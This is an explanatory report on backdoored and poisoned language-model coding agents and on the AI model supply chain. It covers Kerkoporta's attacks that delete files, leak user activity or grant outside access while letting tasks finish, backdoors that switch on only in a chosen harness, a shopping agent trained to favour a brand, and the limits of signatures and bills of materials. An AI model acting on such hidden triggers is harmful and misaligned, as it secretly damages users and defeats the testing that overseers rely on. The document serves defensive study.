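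### From insecure code to tool use

Two studies in 2024 extended backdoors from text to actions. In *BadAgent*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three models with 6 to 13 billion parameters on poisoned examples of agents operating a computer, navigating websites and shopping online. When the trigger was present, the agents took the attacker's chosen action in at least 85% of tests for every combination of model, task and training method. They never took it on clean inputs.

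Wang and colleagues also tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on clean data, but the attack still succeeded at least 90% of the time. The amount of clean training may explain why Zhan and colleagues found much lower rates. The clean dataset in *BadAgent* was smaller than the poisoned one and contained at most a few hundred examples, which is probably closer to what a small team would use than 5,000 records of completed tasks.

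An agent can also meet a trigger in more places than a chatbot can. *Watch Out for Your Agents!* (Yang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) used a model with 7 billion parameters to compare triggers in the user's request with triggers in text the agent read while working. The researchers trained a shopping agent to favour one brand, using 50 poisoned examples that made up 2.6% of its training data. The agent chose that brand in 100% of tests when the trigger was in the request and 78% when it was in the search results. Clean agents chose the brand in 7% to 9% of the search-result tests, so some of the 78% is coincidence.

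They also built an agent that learned to send translation requests to one outside tool the attacker had chosen. The tool's operator could then have read the text. The agent's translations were correct, and it completed about as many tasks as a clean agent, so anyone who checked only the finished translations would have found nothing wrong.

These early agents wrote their actions as ordinary text that the surrounding program had to interpret, and most of their tasks were short. Today's coding harnesses describe their tools to the model in a more standard, structured way. This makes it easy to run one model in several harnesses, but it could also let one poisoned model do harm in all of them.

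### Kerkoporta

*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested that possibility with current coding agents. Its attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model, publishes the new checkpoint with an attractive claim about its coding ability and has no further contact with it. The attacker knows how the common harnesses present tools and files to a model, because anyone can run a harness with their own model. The trigger reaches the agent in the result of a tool call, such as the contents of a file, so the user's request can be innocent.

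The researchers used two models from the Qwen3.5 family, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, because people can run models of this size on ordinary hardware. They tested the models in Claude Code and Codex, the commercial coding harnesses from Anthropic and OpenAI, and in an open-source harness called Pi. Separate versions of the backdoor destroyed the agent's working files, leaked a record of what the user did on the machine, and gave an outsider access to the machine. In the last two cases, the agent could then finish the user's task as normal.

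For the main test, the researchers gave the agent a routine request in each of five well-known open-source projects that had not been used in the training. They ran each request 20 times with the trigger in the project and 20 times without it, in isolated environments. They counted an attack as successful only if the harness executed the tool call and the call had its intended effect. This is a stricter test than the one used by Hu and colleagues, who searched for a command in the model's answer.

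| Model and type of harm | Success, lower poison rate | Success, higher poison rate | False triggers, higher poison rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, files destroyed | 63.4% | 84.4% | 0% |
| 4 billion, activity leaked | 32.7% | 94.8% | 0% |
| 4 billion, outside access | 44.3% | 89.7% | 0% |
| 9 billion, files destroyed | 49.2% | 94.0% | 0% |
| 9 billion, activity leaked | 58.4% | 84.1% | 0% |
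| 9 billion, outside access | 57.9% | 89.0% | 5.0% |

These results are for Claude Code. The success rates cover only the runs in which the agent encountered the trigger, which were 90 to 99% of the total. The 96.2% figure in the paper's abstract comes from the smaller model with the leaking backdoor after additional training.

Syros and colleagues' lower and higher poison rates were 25% and 50% of the number of original clean examples. The training set also contained extra clean examples, so under the earlier definition of ρ the rates were about 17% and 25%. By either measure, they are far above the 3% that a contributor to a shared dataset might manage to poison.

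Even at the lower rate, the attack succeeded at least 85.9% of the time on tasks resembling the training data. Its average success rates on the five unfamiliar projects were between 32.7% and 63.4% at that same rate. Testing only on familiar tasks can therefore greatly overstate how well a backdoor would work in an unfamiliar codebase.

The false-trigger rate was zero in every condition but one, where the larger model attempted the attack in 5 of 20 clean runs on a single project. Each zero is based on 100 runs, so the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. A team that runs its agent thousands of times might therefore see a backdoor misfire that these tests missed, though it would still have to recognise the misfire as a sign of a backdoor.

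The backdoor also worked in harnesses that were not used in its training. The researchers had trained it on examples in Claude Code's format, and in this comparison the 4-billion-parameter model carried out the attack in 97.0% of runs in Claude Code, 74.0% in Pi and 37.3% in Codex. The 9-billion-parameter model did so in 91.0%, 77.0% and 63.0% of runs, respectively. The researchers think the rate fell most in Codex because Codex expects shell commands in a different form from the one the model had learned.

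Attack rates varied widely between projects. In one of the five, the smaller model attacked every time in Claude Code and never in either of the other two harnesses.

### What happened to the models' coding scores

Planting the backdoor made the models worse at ordinary work, as measured by TerminalBench-Lite, a set of tasks in a command-line terminal, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, each with tests to check the solution.

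| Model and stage | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, original | 31.0 | 42.9 | – |
| 4 billion, after poisoned fine-tuning | 24.1 | 38.1 | 94.8% |
| 4 billion, after reinforcement learning | 35.6 | 40.9 | 96.2% |
| 9 billion, original | 40.9 | 54.3 | – |
| 9 billion, after poisoned fine-tuning | 35.8 | 47.4 | 84.1% |
| 9 billion, after reinforcement learning | 36.5 | 47.3 | 83.8% |

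The first drop may come mainly from fine-tuning itself rather than from the poison. Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate fixed examples, here written by a much larger model, and this can pull it away from methods that already worked for it. Syros and colleagues cite earlier work in which small coding models lost about five points after fine-tuning on clean data. Their own models also reasoned at greater length after fine-tuning and ran out of time more often. On SWE-bench Verified, runs that hit the time limit rose from 103 to 137 for the smaller model and from 46 to 92 for the larger.

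Reinforcement learning is better suited to repairing this damage because it lets a model attempt tasks in its own way and rewards it for solving them. A short round brought the smaller model close to its original score on SWE-bench Verified and above it on TerminalBench-Lite. The backdoor survived, presumably because the training tasks did not contain the trigger. The harmful behaviour almost never occurred during training, so the rewards could not discourage it.

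The smaller model's gain on TerminalBench-Lite is not evidence that backdoors improve performance, because the original models did not receive the same extra training. A clean model given that training might have improved as much or more. However, someone choosing between the two downloads would see only that the poisoned model scored higher.

The recovery was much weaker in the larger, 9-billion-parameter model. Its final scores were still 4.4 and 7.0 points below the original's, and reinforcement learning produced no overall gain on SWE-bench Verified. The paper's more favourable account relies on scores that exclude timed-out runs. On those scores, the larger model finished above its original on TerminalBench-Lite (57.8 against 51.3) and slightly below it on SWE-bench Verified (57.9 against 59.2). Those figures help explain the loss, but a user whose agent runs out of time still doesn't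 have a solution. The claim that a poisoned model can match or beat the original is well supported for the smaller model on one benchmark, and only partly supported elsewhere.

### Why a benchmark score cannot clear a model

A benchmark score is an average over a fixed set of tasks. If r(f, x) is the credit between 0 and 1 that model f earns on task x, then its score on n tasks is

score(f) = (1/n) × Σ r(f, x).

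Suppose g is a backdoored copy of f that behaves exactly like f when the trigger is absent, and none of the n tasks contains the trigger. Every term in the sum is then the same for both models, so their scores are equal. This holds whether the attack success rate is 1% or 100%, because that rate is measured on inputs with the trigger. Adding more tasks without the trigger would only give a more precise measure of how the models perform in its absence.

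A real backdoor may occasionally fire without its trigger, but this hardly makes it easier to detect with a benchmark. If the false-trigger rate is φ, the expected scores with and without the backdoor can differ by at most φ. At the 0.05% rate in the earlier example, a 500-task benchmark would contain 0.25 misfires on average, changing the expected score by at most 0.05 percentage points. The standard error of a score around 43% on that many tasks is much larger, at about two percentage points.

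Most agent benchmarks can also miss a backdoor because they check the final result, for instance by running a project's tests. The translation agent from 2024 would have passed such a check even with its trigger present, since its answers were right. Two of the three Kerkoporta attacks were likewise designed to run alongside the user's task and let it finish.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) also states that a model's backdoor can go undetected in standard functional tests and activate only under rare conditions. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), another survey, adds that a backdoor in an agent may stay dormant until a particular stage of tool use, which a test of single questions and answers would never reach.

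A large drop in a model's score can still be a warning sign. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, the 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7% of a set of software problems before they planted the backdoor and 6.7% afterwards. A team that compared the download with the original would have had good reason to reject it. But a smaller drop is weak evidence of a backdoor, since honest fine-tuning can also lower scores, and an attacker who works to repair the model may leave no drop.

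The tester's choice of harness also matters. The researchers measured the attack in Claude Code, Pi and Codex, but the benchmark scores for the Kerkoporta models came from a fourth harness, Terminus 2. This is reasonable for comparing coding ability. However, the differences between the first three harnesses show that a model's behaviour in one harness is a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

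An attacker can exploit this. In another experiment, the researchers made the backdoor depend on the harness as well as the trigger. In the intended harness, the attack succeeded in 62.8% of runs with the smaller model and 95.0% with the larger. In Pi it never succeeded, even with the trigger present, so even a tester who knew the trigger would have concluded that the model was safe if they tested it only there.

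A team should therefore test a model in the harness version it will deploy, with the same tools enabled, and check the agent's actions as well as its finished work. This removes one way of missing a backdoor, but finding an undisclosed trigger is a harder problem that requires methods other than benchmarking.

### Conditions in the laboratory and in practice

The high poison rates in Kerkoporta matter less for a publisher, who can use any proportion of poisoned examples, than for an outsider who can only post text online. But the results don't show that a few bad contributions to somebody else's dataset could produce an equally reliable backdoor in a modern coding agent.

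Both models were small, and the larger one was not consistently easier or harder to attack, so the results can't be extrapolated to models with hundreds of billions of parameters. The researchers also didn't test whether their backdoor would survive fine-tuning by someone who downloaded the model. Zhan and colleagues' results suggest that much of the backdoor might not survive unless the attacker had planned for fine-tuning.

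The researchers used an artificial marker as the trigger and placed it where the agent would find it. A real attacker would have to get the marker into something the victim's agent reads. This could be difficult with a company's private code, but a bug report might be enough to reach the open-source team in the earlier example.

The tests also gave the agents considerable freedom. Syros and colleagues left out cases where a person intervenes while the agent works, and a cautious reviewer or tight permissions could have stopped some of the attacks. The models' written reasoning could also reveal the attack to anyone who read it, but few people read every line an agent produces, and the harm may already be done by the time they do.

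### Conditional behaviour without a known attacker

A model can write worse code under particular conditions even if nobody intended it to. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, reports a possible case. CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It ran the model directly, without DeepSeek's app or online service, so any unusual behaviour had to come from the model.

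The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of who the code was for. Some descriptions mentioned subjects that the Chinese government probably considers sensitive, but none of the descriptions were relevant to the task. The researchers sent every combination to the model five times, for 30,250 requests in total. A second language model rated the security of each answer, and it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 answers that a person had also rated.

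DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added description, and 27.2% of the time when it described an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is a relative increase of about 43%, which CrowdStrike rounds to "almost 50%".

The evidence for this comparison is weaker than it may seem from the total of 30,250 requests, because each description accounts for only 250 answers. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers and the answers are independent, chance would produce a gap this large between two given descriptions about 3% of the time. With 120 descriptions to compare against the baseline, a few such gaps would be likely even if the descriptions had no effect. CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the Falun Gong religious movement led to significantly less secure code, but it does not publish the rates for each subject or describe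 a correction for the number of comparisons.

Other observations support this. The model refused 45% of coding requests connected with Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. Sometimes it wrote a detailed plan for the code before refusing. CrowdStrike also repeatedly asked it for a complete website for a Uyghur community. Every version had severe security flaws, and 35% stored passwords insecurely. A website for a football fan club had milder flaws. The website comparison was informal, and a complicated request gives any model more opportunities for error.

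CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests another explanation, which it did not test, based on Chinese rules that require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Training the model to comply with these rules could have taught it to associate certain groups with something bad, and that association might then have affected unrelated work. In a broader version of this effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly elsewhere.

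An unusual setting might also simply distract a model from the task, though that would not easily explain why some settings had more effect than others. The subject matter might also have affected the ratings given by the model that judged the answers when it appeared in the code or comments, and 85 human ratings are too few to rule this out for any one subject.

DeepSeek-R1's pattern looks quite unlike the backdoors that researchers build. In Kerkoporta, the harmful action was almost absent without the trigger and occurred in most runs with it. DeepSeek-R1 often wrote vulnerable code whether or not the prompt mentioned one of these subjects, and the difference was modest. An attacker could hardly rely on that difference, but it could still matter to a team whose legitimate work involves one of the subjects. A general coding benchmark would hide the effect in its average or never include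 the subject, which is why CrowdStrike advises companies to test an assistant in the setting where they will use it.

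## Tampering with model files, and what signatures prove

An attacker can compromise a model after training, either by altering the checkpoint in the publisher's storage, which requires write access, or by uploading an altered copy somewhere else. Different teams usually handle pretraining, fine-tuning and deployment, as the Coalition for Secure AI points out, and the model sits in separate storage between these stages. If the permissions are too loose or nobody signs the files, one insider could alter the weights and affect every application that uses them.

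Teams commonly rely on some mix of three checks: scanning the download for malware, comparing each file's hash with the publisher's, and accepting weights only in safetensors, a file format that holds numbers and a description of their layout but no code. Each check covers only part of a model release.

### A model release, file by file

The weights are the largest part of a release and the hardest to inspect. In July 2023, for a project called PoisonGPT, the French company Mithril Security directly edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. It uploaded the result to Hugging Face, a large public hub for models, under an organisation name one letter away from EleutherAI's. The altered and original models' scores on a benchmark for toxic language differed by about 0.1%.

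PoisonGPT was more limited than later backdoors. Its false answer had no trigger, so anyone who asked the question would have seen it, and the model could not use tools. But the attack needed no poisoned dataset, and common checks still have the same limits. Edited weights are ordinary numbers, so they load normally from safetensors and contain no malicious code for a malware scanner to detect. Comparing the file's hash with that of EleutherAI's own file would have revealed the change, but a user who mistook the look-alike account for the real one would probably have taken the reference hash from there too.

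Pickle, Python's general format for saving objects, is the best known of the older formats that can run code when loaded. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call almost any function on the machine.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) issued the joint guidance that New Zealand's NCSC also publishes, and expanded it in March 2026 with partners that include the US National Security Agency. The agencies recommend formats that cannot execute code and loading options that accept only weights, and they see few significant drawbacks to either. But a loading option protects users only if it is implemented correctly. In April 2025 the maintainers of PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, disclosed that a crafted file could run code even with the weights-only option on. Version 2.6 fixed the flaw.

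Scanners help with the pickle files that remain, but they don't catch every malicious one. ReversingLabs, a security company that sells its own scanning software, found two malicious models that Picklescan, Hugging Face's tool for checking pickle files, had missed.

Safetensors also doesn't protect against code in a separate file. Models with an unusual design often need their own code, which the user has to allow to run. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* that nearly half of the top 60 text-generation models on Hugging Face needed this permission. They also cite a count of more than 45,000 repositories across five platforms with model code that runs automatically. None of the platforms ran that code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach.

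Their experiment shows what such code could do even if the training machine has no network connection. The attacker publishes a model with hidden logic in its code. A company downloads the model, fine-tunes it on private data and offers the result as an online service. During fine-tuning, the hidden code searches for secrets such as access keys and phone numbers and makes the model memorise them. The attacker later recovers them by querying the service, and can tell genuine secrets from ones the model made up.

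Li and colleagues tested this mainly on a model with 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on datasets of 6,500 to about 14,400 examples of code, medical questions or emails, in which they had planted artificial secrets. They report a success rate above 98% in their default setting, counting only secrets recovered character for character. The attack also got past the code audits they tried. A hash comparison would not have helped, because the malicious author is the publisher and the hash is correct.

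This theft works only if outsiders can query the finished model. The team in the earlier example uses its model internally, so an attacker would have trouble getting the secrets out. But the team also lets custom code run, which would allow much cruder attacks because the code can do anything the team's account can.

In LoRA, a common method for making adapters, a large table of weights W stays fixed and the adapter supplies two thin tables, B and A. Leaving aside a scaling factor, the program adds their product to the original:

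W′ = W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and the thin tables are 16 numbers wide, the adapter holds 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many as W. Because the adapter is so small, a team might carefully verify a 16-gigabyte base model but barely check the adapter, even though it can alter every answer. Safetensors and malware scanners are no more useful against a malicious adapter than against edited base weights. A matching hash shows only that the team received the adapter its author uploaded.

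Tokenizers and chat templates are mostly readable text. The tokenizer also turns the model's output tokens back into text, so a changed entry could replace a word after the model has chosen correctly, making a sound model appear to recommend the wrong package. A chat template is a small program, and an altered one could add instructions that the user never sees. If it added them only under certain conditions, it would amount to a backdoor that leaves the weights unchanged. A scanner that searches for malicious code is likely to miss an instruction in plain English. Templates can also deliver ordinary malware. llama-cpp-python, a program for running models locally, had a flaw, fixed in 2024, that let a template run arbitrary code.

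Many people download quantized copies of models instead of the publisher's own files. Quantization makes a model smaller by storing each weight less precisely, in the simplest case by rounding it to the nearest step on a grid. With steps of 0.1, both 0.26 and 0.34 become 0.3, so many different full-precision models share one quantized copy. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira, Vero and colleagues used this to build models that behaved well at full precision but harmfully once a user quantized them, so tests of the original would have missed the problem.

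The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest compressing, pruning or fine-tuning a model before use, because this can disrupt malware hidden in the weights. The advice is reasonable for malware, but each of these steps produces a new model, which the team then needs to test.

A merged copy combines several models, often by averaging their weights, or builds an adapter permanently into its base model. Its hash doesn't match those of the original files, even if the person who made it was honest. The same is true of quantized copies. It is safest for the team to verify the original files and make the copy itself.

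| Part of the release | What a change can do | Does safetensors help? | Would a malware scanner detect it? | Would a comparison with the publisher's hash detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Plant a false fact, a bias or a backdoor | No | No | Yes |
| Pickle file | Run code when a program loads it | Yes, if it replaces the pickle file | Often, with known gaps | Yes |
| Custom model code | Run code at any time, including during fine-tuning | No | Sometimes | Yes, unless the publisher is the attacker |
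| Adapter | Change any answer the model gives | No | No | Only changes made after its author uploaded it |
| Tokenizer | Alter text on its way in or out | No | No | Yes, if the publisher hashed this file too |
| Chat template | Add hidden instructions | No | Rarely | Yes, if the publisher hashed this file too |
| Quantized or merged copy | Any of the above, or behaviour that the original lacks | No | No, if the change is in the weights | No, because even an honest copy differs |

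### Model names that change hands

Most programs fetch a model by name, in the form author/model. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 security research group, showed that an attacker can take over a trusted model's name. After an author deletes their Hugging Face account, anyone can register the account name and upload a malicious model under the old model's full name. Programs that still request that name will then download the malicious model.

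If the model disappeared along with the account, programs that relied on it will have stopped working for a while, and somebody may have investigated. A transfer is harder to notice because users see no interruption. When an author moves a model to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one. If the author then deletes the old account and an attacker registers the same account name, the attacker's model takes precedence over the redirect.

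Saraf and Balassiano tried this on two commercial services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both offered models from Hugging Face whose authors had deleted their accounts. For each service, they registered an abandoned name and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their own servers. Deploying the model gave them access to the environment in which it ran. On Vertex AI, they reached a container with limited access to other systems. On Azure, they gained the endpoint's permissions, which could have given an attacker initial access to a customer's account. They removed the code afterwards. They also found thousands of open-source projects, some of them popular, that referred to names anyone could register.

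The researchers told Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose authors have left and blocks their deployment. This protects users of only one catalogue, and when the researchers published in September 2025, they still considered the problem unsolved for anyone who fetches models by name alone.

A team can protect itself by pinning the model, which means requesting a specific commit. A commit is a recorded version of a repository, identified by a hash that depends on its contents. Someone who takes over the name cannot give different files the same identifier, so the download fails instead of delivering the attacker's model. If the model's custom code comes from another repository, the team has to pin that too. Saraf and Balassiano also recommend keeping a scanned copy in the team's own storage and searching the codebase for model names, which appear in default settings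 and even in comments.

### From a hash to a signature

A cryptographic hash function H turns a file of any size into a short number, typically 256 bits long. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash as a given one. Since a model release has several files, the publisher makes a manifest, a list of each file's path and hash:

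M = {(path₁, H(file₁)), …, (pathₙ, H(fileₙ))}.

The list has to be complete. If it leaves out the chat template, an attacker can rewrite the template and every comparison will still succeed.

A hash is no evidence of who computed it. Someone who controls the download page can replace the file and the hash together. A digital signature deals with this by using a pair of keys. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key, and anyone can then use the matching public key to compute

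Verify(public key, M, signature) = true or false.

The result is true only if someone with the private key signed exactly that manifest.

In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of Model Signing, a tool that hashes the files in a model's directory and puts one signature on the list of hashes. Publishers can use their existing keys or Sigstore, a free service that gives a short-lived certificate to someone who logs in with an existing account and records the signing in a public log. With Sigstore, a publisher has no permanent key for an attacker to steal, and can search the log for signatures in its name that it didn't make.

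Anyone who checks a signature also has to decide whose signature to expect, because an attacker can sign a malicious model under their own identity and the signature will be valid. Even a signature from the expected identity is not enough if an attacker has taken control of that identity, as with the malicious npm release of September 2026 that had valid provenance.

Signatures are also useful inside a developer's organisation. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing every checkpoint and verifying it before the next stage of training begins, since insiders often attack through storage.

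### Attesting how a model was trained

A signature on the finished files doesn't show how the publisher made them. An attestation is a signed statement about that process. SLSA defines an attestation for ordinary software that identifies the finished file by its hash and records which system built it, what instructions the system followed and what inputs it used. SLSA's levels grade the protection against false records. Level 1 only requires the record to exist. At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs it. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key out of reach of the people who start the builds.

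A developer could record a training run in the same way, with the starting checkpoint, datasets, code and settings as inputs and the new checkpoint as output. The Coalition for Secure AI proposes a manifest of the training data that lists each source's origin, version, hash, token count and any processing. It also wants developers to protect the record of how much data comes from each type of source, for instance 80% from highly trusted sources, 15% from news and 5% from forums. Someone who changed those proportions could bias the model without altering the data files.

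With such a record, an insider could not easily swap a dataset after its approval or start training from a different checkpoint. But the record's value depends on who produced it. If a publisher writes the attestation on its own machines, customers still mostly have to trust the publisher. An attestation from an independent service would be more convincing, but SLSA was designed for short, isolated builds, while a large training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, usually under the publisher's control.

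An honest and complete record can still describe poisoned data, because hashes and signatures don't detect changes made before publication. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners hope lineage tracking, which would show every change to a dataset since its creation, will help, but they say the methods are still in development.

### Bills of materials for models and data

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components and how they are related. In July 2026, the US agency CISA and partners from many countries updated the recommended contents in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), one of the partners, notes that AI systems may need additional entries.

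An AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, adds those entries for models and datasets. In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries agreed on a list of 50 elements in seven clusters (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026). A model's entry should give its producer, version and hash, how it was trained and which earlier model it came from. A dataset's entry should give its hash, its original sources and how the data was collected, processed and labelled. Whoever compiles the list should mark a model's hash as unknown if they can't access the model file, as is normal with a hosted model.

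The list has gaps that matter to a team running agents. It mentions tokenizers but not chat templates or adapters, although a careful author could list an adapter as a separate model. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group also considered an element for how much a system can decide by itself, which would have helped users judge the damage a compromise could do. The group left it out, partly because jurisdictions may handle the question differently.

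In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue that the G7 agencies' list can't serve as a minimum when the agencies themselves call it "not mandatory". They also consider entries such as "security controls" too open-ended for different organisations to fill in consistently. They would start with a smaller set of entries that publishers can manage now, agreed in an open process with industry and researchers. A shorter list is probably more useful if publishers would ignore a long one, but it would still need the hash and origin of every dataset, because nobody could use it to trace poisoned data without them.

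Software tools can already exchange this information using the two most common SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX. Both can describe models and datasets, including their origins, lineage and licences.

Adoption is much harder to measure. Friedman and Leiserson described the practical use of AIBOMs as "nascent" in June 2026. They mention several companies that offer to create AIBOMs, at least two open-source projects, and more than one major contractor that claims to keep them internally. These examples show interest but don't establish a rate of adoption. Ordinary SBOMs are further along, with one tracker listing 88 related standards and regulations. The EU's AI Act requires detailed technical documentation for some systems, but not an AIBOM. Model signing has some large users, including the chip company NVIDIA, which began signing the models in its catalogue in 2025. A team that downloads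 an adapter from a stranger probably won't find a signature or a list of training data.

### A valid signature on a poisoned model

Suppose the team in the earlier example insists on both. It replaces the stranger's adapter with one from a reputable company, which fine-tuned it on a public dataset of 10,000 coding examples. The company is honest and careful, but it doesn't know that a contributor to the dataset planted 300 examples that teach a backdoor.

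The company recorded the dataset's hash, trained the adapter, and signed the files together with an attestation and an AIBOM. When the team checks them, every check correctly passes. The signature belongs to the company, and every file matches the manifest. The attestation describes a training run with the expected base model, code and dataset, and the dataset's hash matches the one on its public page.

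The team has established that the company published these files and that nobody has changed them since. If it trusts the attestation, it also knows which data the company used. It still does not know whether the data were clean or what the adapter will do when the trigger appears. The verification program compared hashes and checked a signature but never ran the model. The 300 poisoned examples were already in the dataset when its maintainers first computed the hash, so a matching hash shows only that all 10,000 examples, including those 300, are unchanged.

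If the original model has a backdoor, a copy that passes the signature check has it too, because identical files run in the same way have the same hidden behaviour. A malicious publisher could also sign its own checkpoint under its real identity and pass all of these checks.

The team has to test the model to learn how it behaves. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), which summarises that March's changes to the joint guidance, lists new sections on performance testing and on quarantining and testing data.

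### Why repeating the training is rarely an answer

People can sometimes check ordinary software by repeating the build. If independent people follow the published instructions and all get the same bytes, they have good evidence that the program came from the published source. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest a similar check for models, in which the developer releases the components and instructions, and users produce the model themselves and compare checksums.

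Training usually defeats this, because computers store numbers with limited precision and the order of a calculation affects the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 disappears in rounding, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A graphics chip divides long sums among many units that work in parallel, and may add up the parts in a different order each time. The differences are normally tiny. But each training step starts from the weights that the last one produced:

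wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η g(wₜ),

where g is the gradient, which shows how the error changes with each weight, and η sets the size of the step. A difference in the last digit of one weight changes the next gradient, which changes more weights at the following step. After thousands of steps, two runs can produce equally capable models with different numbers throughout. A single different bit would have been enough to change the hash.

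Developers can often get identical results by fixing the random choices, the order of calculation, the software and the type of chip, though this slows training somewhat. Repeating the training this way may be feasible for a small adapter. A sceptic who wanted to repeat the training of a large model would also need the complete dataset, which publishers seldom release, and possibly millions of dollars' worth of computing.

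Even repeating the training exactly would not have protected the team in the example. The poison was in the dataset, so training on the same 10,000 examples would have reproduced the company's adapter, including the backdoor. It would still have ruled out tampering between the dataset and the finished files.

### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, described a related problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler turns readable source code into a form the machine can run. Thompson explained how to alter a compiler so that it would add a secret way in whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source would see this change, so he described a second one, which made the compiler put both changes into the new compiler whenever it compiled its own source. The attacker could then delete both changes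 from the source, and anyone who compiled the clean source with the altered compiler would still get an altered compiler. Thompson concluded that reading source code cannot protect people from untrusted code, and that they can fully trust only code they wrote entirely themselves.

Reading the training code gives even less assurance about a model, since most of the behaviour comes from the data. The tools used for training can also introduce a backdoor that appears in neither the code nor the data. The Coalition for Secure AI lists altered framework code and compromised precompiled programs among the risks. Models also write and filter training data for other models, so a hidden trait might pass from one model to the next, somewhat as Thompson's alterations did. In the subliminal-learning experiments, however, this mostly required the models to share a base model.

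A poisoned model is in one respect easier to detect than Thompson's attack, which could leave no trace in the source. The poisoned examples stay in the dataset, where someone who has the data and knows what to look for can find them.

The remedy for Thompson's attack is harder to apply to models. In 2005 David A. Wheeler proposed compiling the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated, trusted compiler, then using the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and compilation is deterministic, the final program will match it bit for bit. The method works because any two correct compilers must translate the same source into programs that do the same thing. Two training runs on the same data can produce models that behave differently even without tampering, so a mismatch between the models would not be evidence of an attack.

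### Stopping substitution and making recall possible

Despite these limits, signatures arguably do well at their intended job of preventing substitution, where users receive a different model from the one they wanted. PoisonGPT and the attacks on reused names both depended on substitution. Someone who registers an abandoned account name doesn't get the former owner's signing key or identity, so a team that checks for the expected signer would reject the replacement. A signature check would also have exposed PoisonGPT if EleutherAI had signed its models and users had known whose signature to expect. If substitution is blocked, an attacker has to compromise the publisher or poison its data, and both are usually more work than uploading a file.

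Provenance also makes a recall possible. Suppose a researcher discovers the 300 poisoned examples six months after the team adopted its adapter. The team can search its AIBOMs for the dataset's hash and learn within minutes that it is affected. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to keep a registry of the exact model versions they have verified, tested and approved. With that registry, the team can see when it started using the adapter and which of its releases it needs to recheck. Without these records, it would have to ask every publisher what data they had used, and some might not know.

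A search by hash finds only exact copies. Reordering a dataset's rows or taking a subset changes the hash, so publishers need to record which datasets came from which. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group includes an element for this in its bill of materials, but cautions that a bill of materials is not enough unless organisations connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners and security advisories. Volunteers who make merged and quantized copies of models have little reason to record where those copies came from, so a recall could easily miss the versions that many small teams run.

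## Model drift: when behaviour changes after a model has been approved

A registry of approved versions helps only if the approved version is the one that runs. Suppose the team in the earlier example switches to a hosted model to avoid maintaining model files. It tests the model on 200 coding tasks, approves it and writes its name into the agent's configuration. Six months later the name is the same, but the agent has begun to skip tests and misuse a library. This is model drift, and several forms of it occur without any change to the model itself.

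### What can change

Sometimes a model's answers become outdated even though the model has not changed since it was approved. It learned about software libraries from text written before its training ended, so it may recommend a function that a library's maintainers have since removed, or a version in which someone has since found a security flaw.

A provider can update a hosted model or replace it with another under the same name. It can also keep the same weights but change how it serves them, for example by using different chips, storing numbers less precisely or sending requests to another group of servers. A team can also cause drift by retraining its own model on users' corrections and ratings, since every round produces new weights.

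Drift can also come from a component used with the model. An adapter trained on base weights W produces the combined weights W + BA. If the team later replaces the base model with a newer release V of the same shape, the adapter still loads, but the result is V + BA, which nobody has tested. Embedding models cause a similar problem. They turn passages of text into lists of numbers so that a program can find passages with similar meanings. If the team changes its embedding model but keeps the lists computed by the old one, the new numbers can't be meaningfully compared with the old ones. The agent may then retrieve the wrong documentation and write worse code, even though the model that writes the code is unchanged.

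| What changes | What the customer can see | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| The world around the model | The same version, with more failures on tasks that involve recent software | Take over an abandoned package name that the model still recommends, or exploit old flaws in its suggestions |
| The hosted model | A new version name or release note if the provider publishes one, otherwise only different answers | Cause a change by breaking into the provider's systems or influencing its training data |
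| Serving software, precision or routing | Scattered bad answers, with no change in the model's name | Cause a change from inside the provider or a reseller |
| The team's own model, through retraining | New weights with a new hash | Submit poisoned feedback, if the team accepts it from outsiders |
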